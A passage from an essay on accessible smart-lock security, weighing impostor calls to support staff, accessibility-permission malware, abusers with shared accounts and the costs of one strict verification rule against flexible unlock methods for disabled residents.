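An impostor might call the lock maker, claim to be a disabled customer stuck outside, and ask support staff to turn off the code. Staff would be under pressure to help quickly, and a real customer with unclear speech might sound less convincing than a fluent thief. Staff should therefore not be able to turn off the code by phone. They could instead send someone to the home or call a contact the resident named when setting up the lock.

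Malware can misuse accessibility features too. On Android phones, it has often used the permissions meant for screen readers to press buttons as if it were the owner. Apple's requirement for a physical double-click is awkward, but it prevents anyone from turning on the alternative remotely. A lock maker could keep that protection by requiring a press on the inside of the door or on the switch the resident already uses.

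Neither protects against an abuser who lives in the home or helps with the setup. New features can also extend such a person's access without the resident choosing it. In the Consumer Reports test, hands-free unlocking turned on automatically for the reviewer's wife, who already shared the home's account. A former partner whose name was still on an account would get the feature too.

The lock should announce each change in a form the resident can perceive, list every person and device that can open the door, and let the resident cancel a new unlocking method for several days after the change. The abuser must not be able to delete the record. The announcements must also stay private, because a speaker that told visitors it was using an accessible unlocking mode would reveal that a disabled person lived there. If the resident depends on the abuser for daily care, even a perfect record helps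 only if an outsider checks it with the resident alone.

### The case for one strict rule

A maker could keep one strict rule for every customer. The rule would be easy to test and explain, and nobody could persuade a support worker to relax it. Customers would not have to disclose a disability. Each additional method of verifying identity also gives an attacker another chance. If a door accepted any of three methods, with false acceptance rates of 0.03%, 1% and 5%, and an attacker could try all three, about 6% of attackers would get in, assuming the methods failed independently.

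This is a good reason to switch on only the methods a household needs, but a weaker reason to refuse a method to a household that needs it, because a looser setting on one home's lock does not weaken the neighbors' locks. Locks already on sale do not follow one strict rule. The U400, for example, opens with a metal key, a keypad, a fingerprint, an app, a voice assistant, a tap of the phone or a phone left in a pocket. Most of these methods exist because customers found them convenient.

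A strict rule also leads people to work around it. The Wyze users who could no longer unlock their doors by voice built a way around the PIN, and a family might leave a key under a flowerpot. The home would then be easier to enter, even though the maker's figures would still show a secure lock.

The case for the strict rule is strongest for attacks that can reach many homes at once. No resident needs a stranger's email to open the door, so makers can forbid that for everyone without excluding anyone. They should also require proof that the resident is present and wants the door open, but let the resident give it by voice, with a switch, with a glance or with a tag on a wheelchair.
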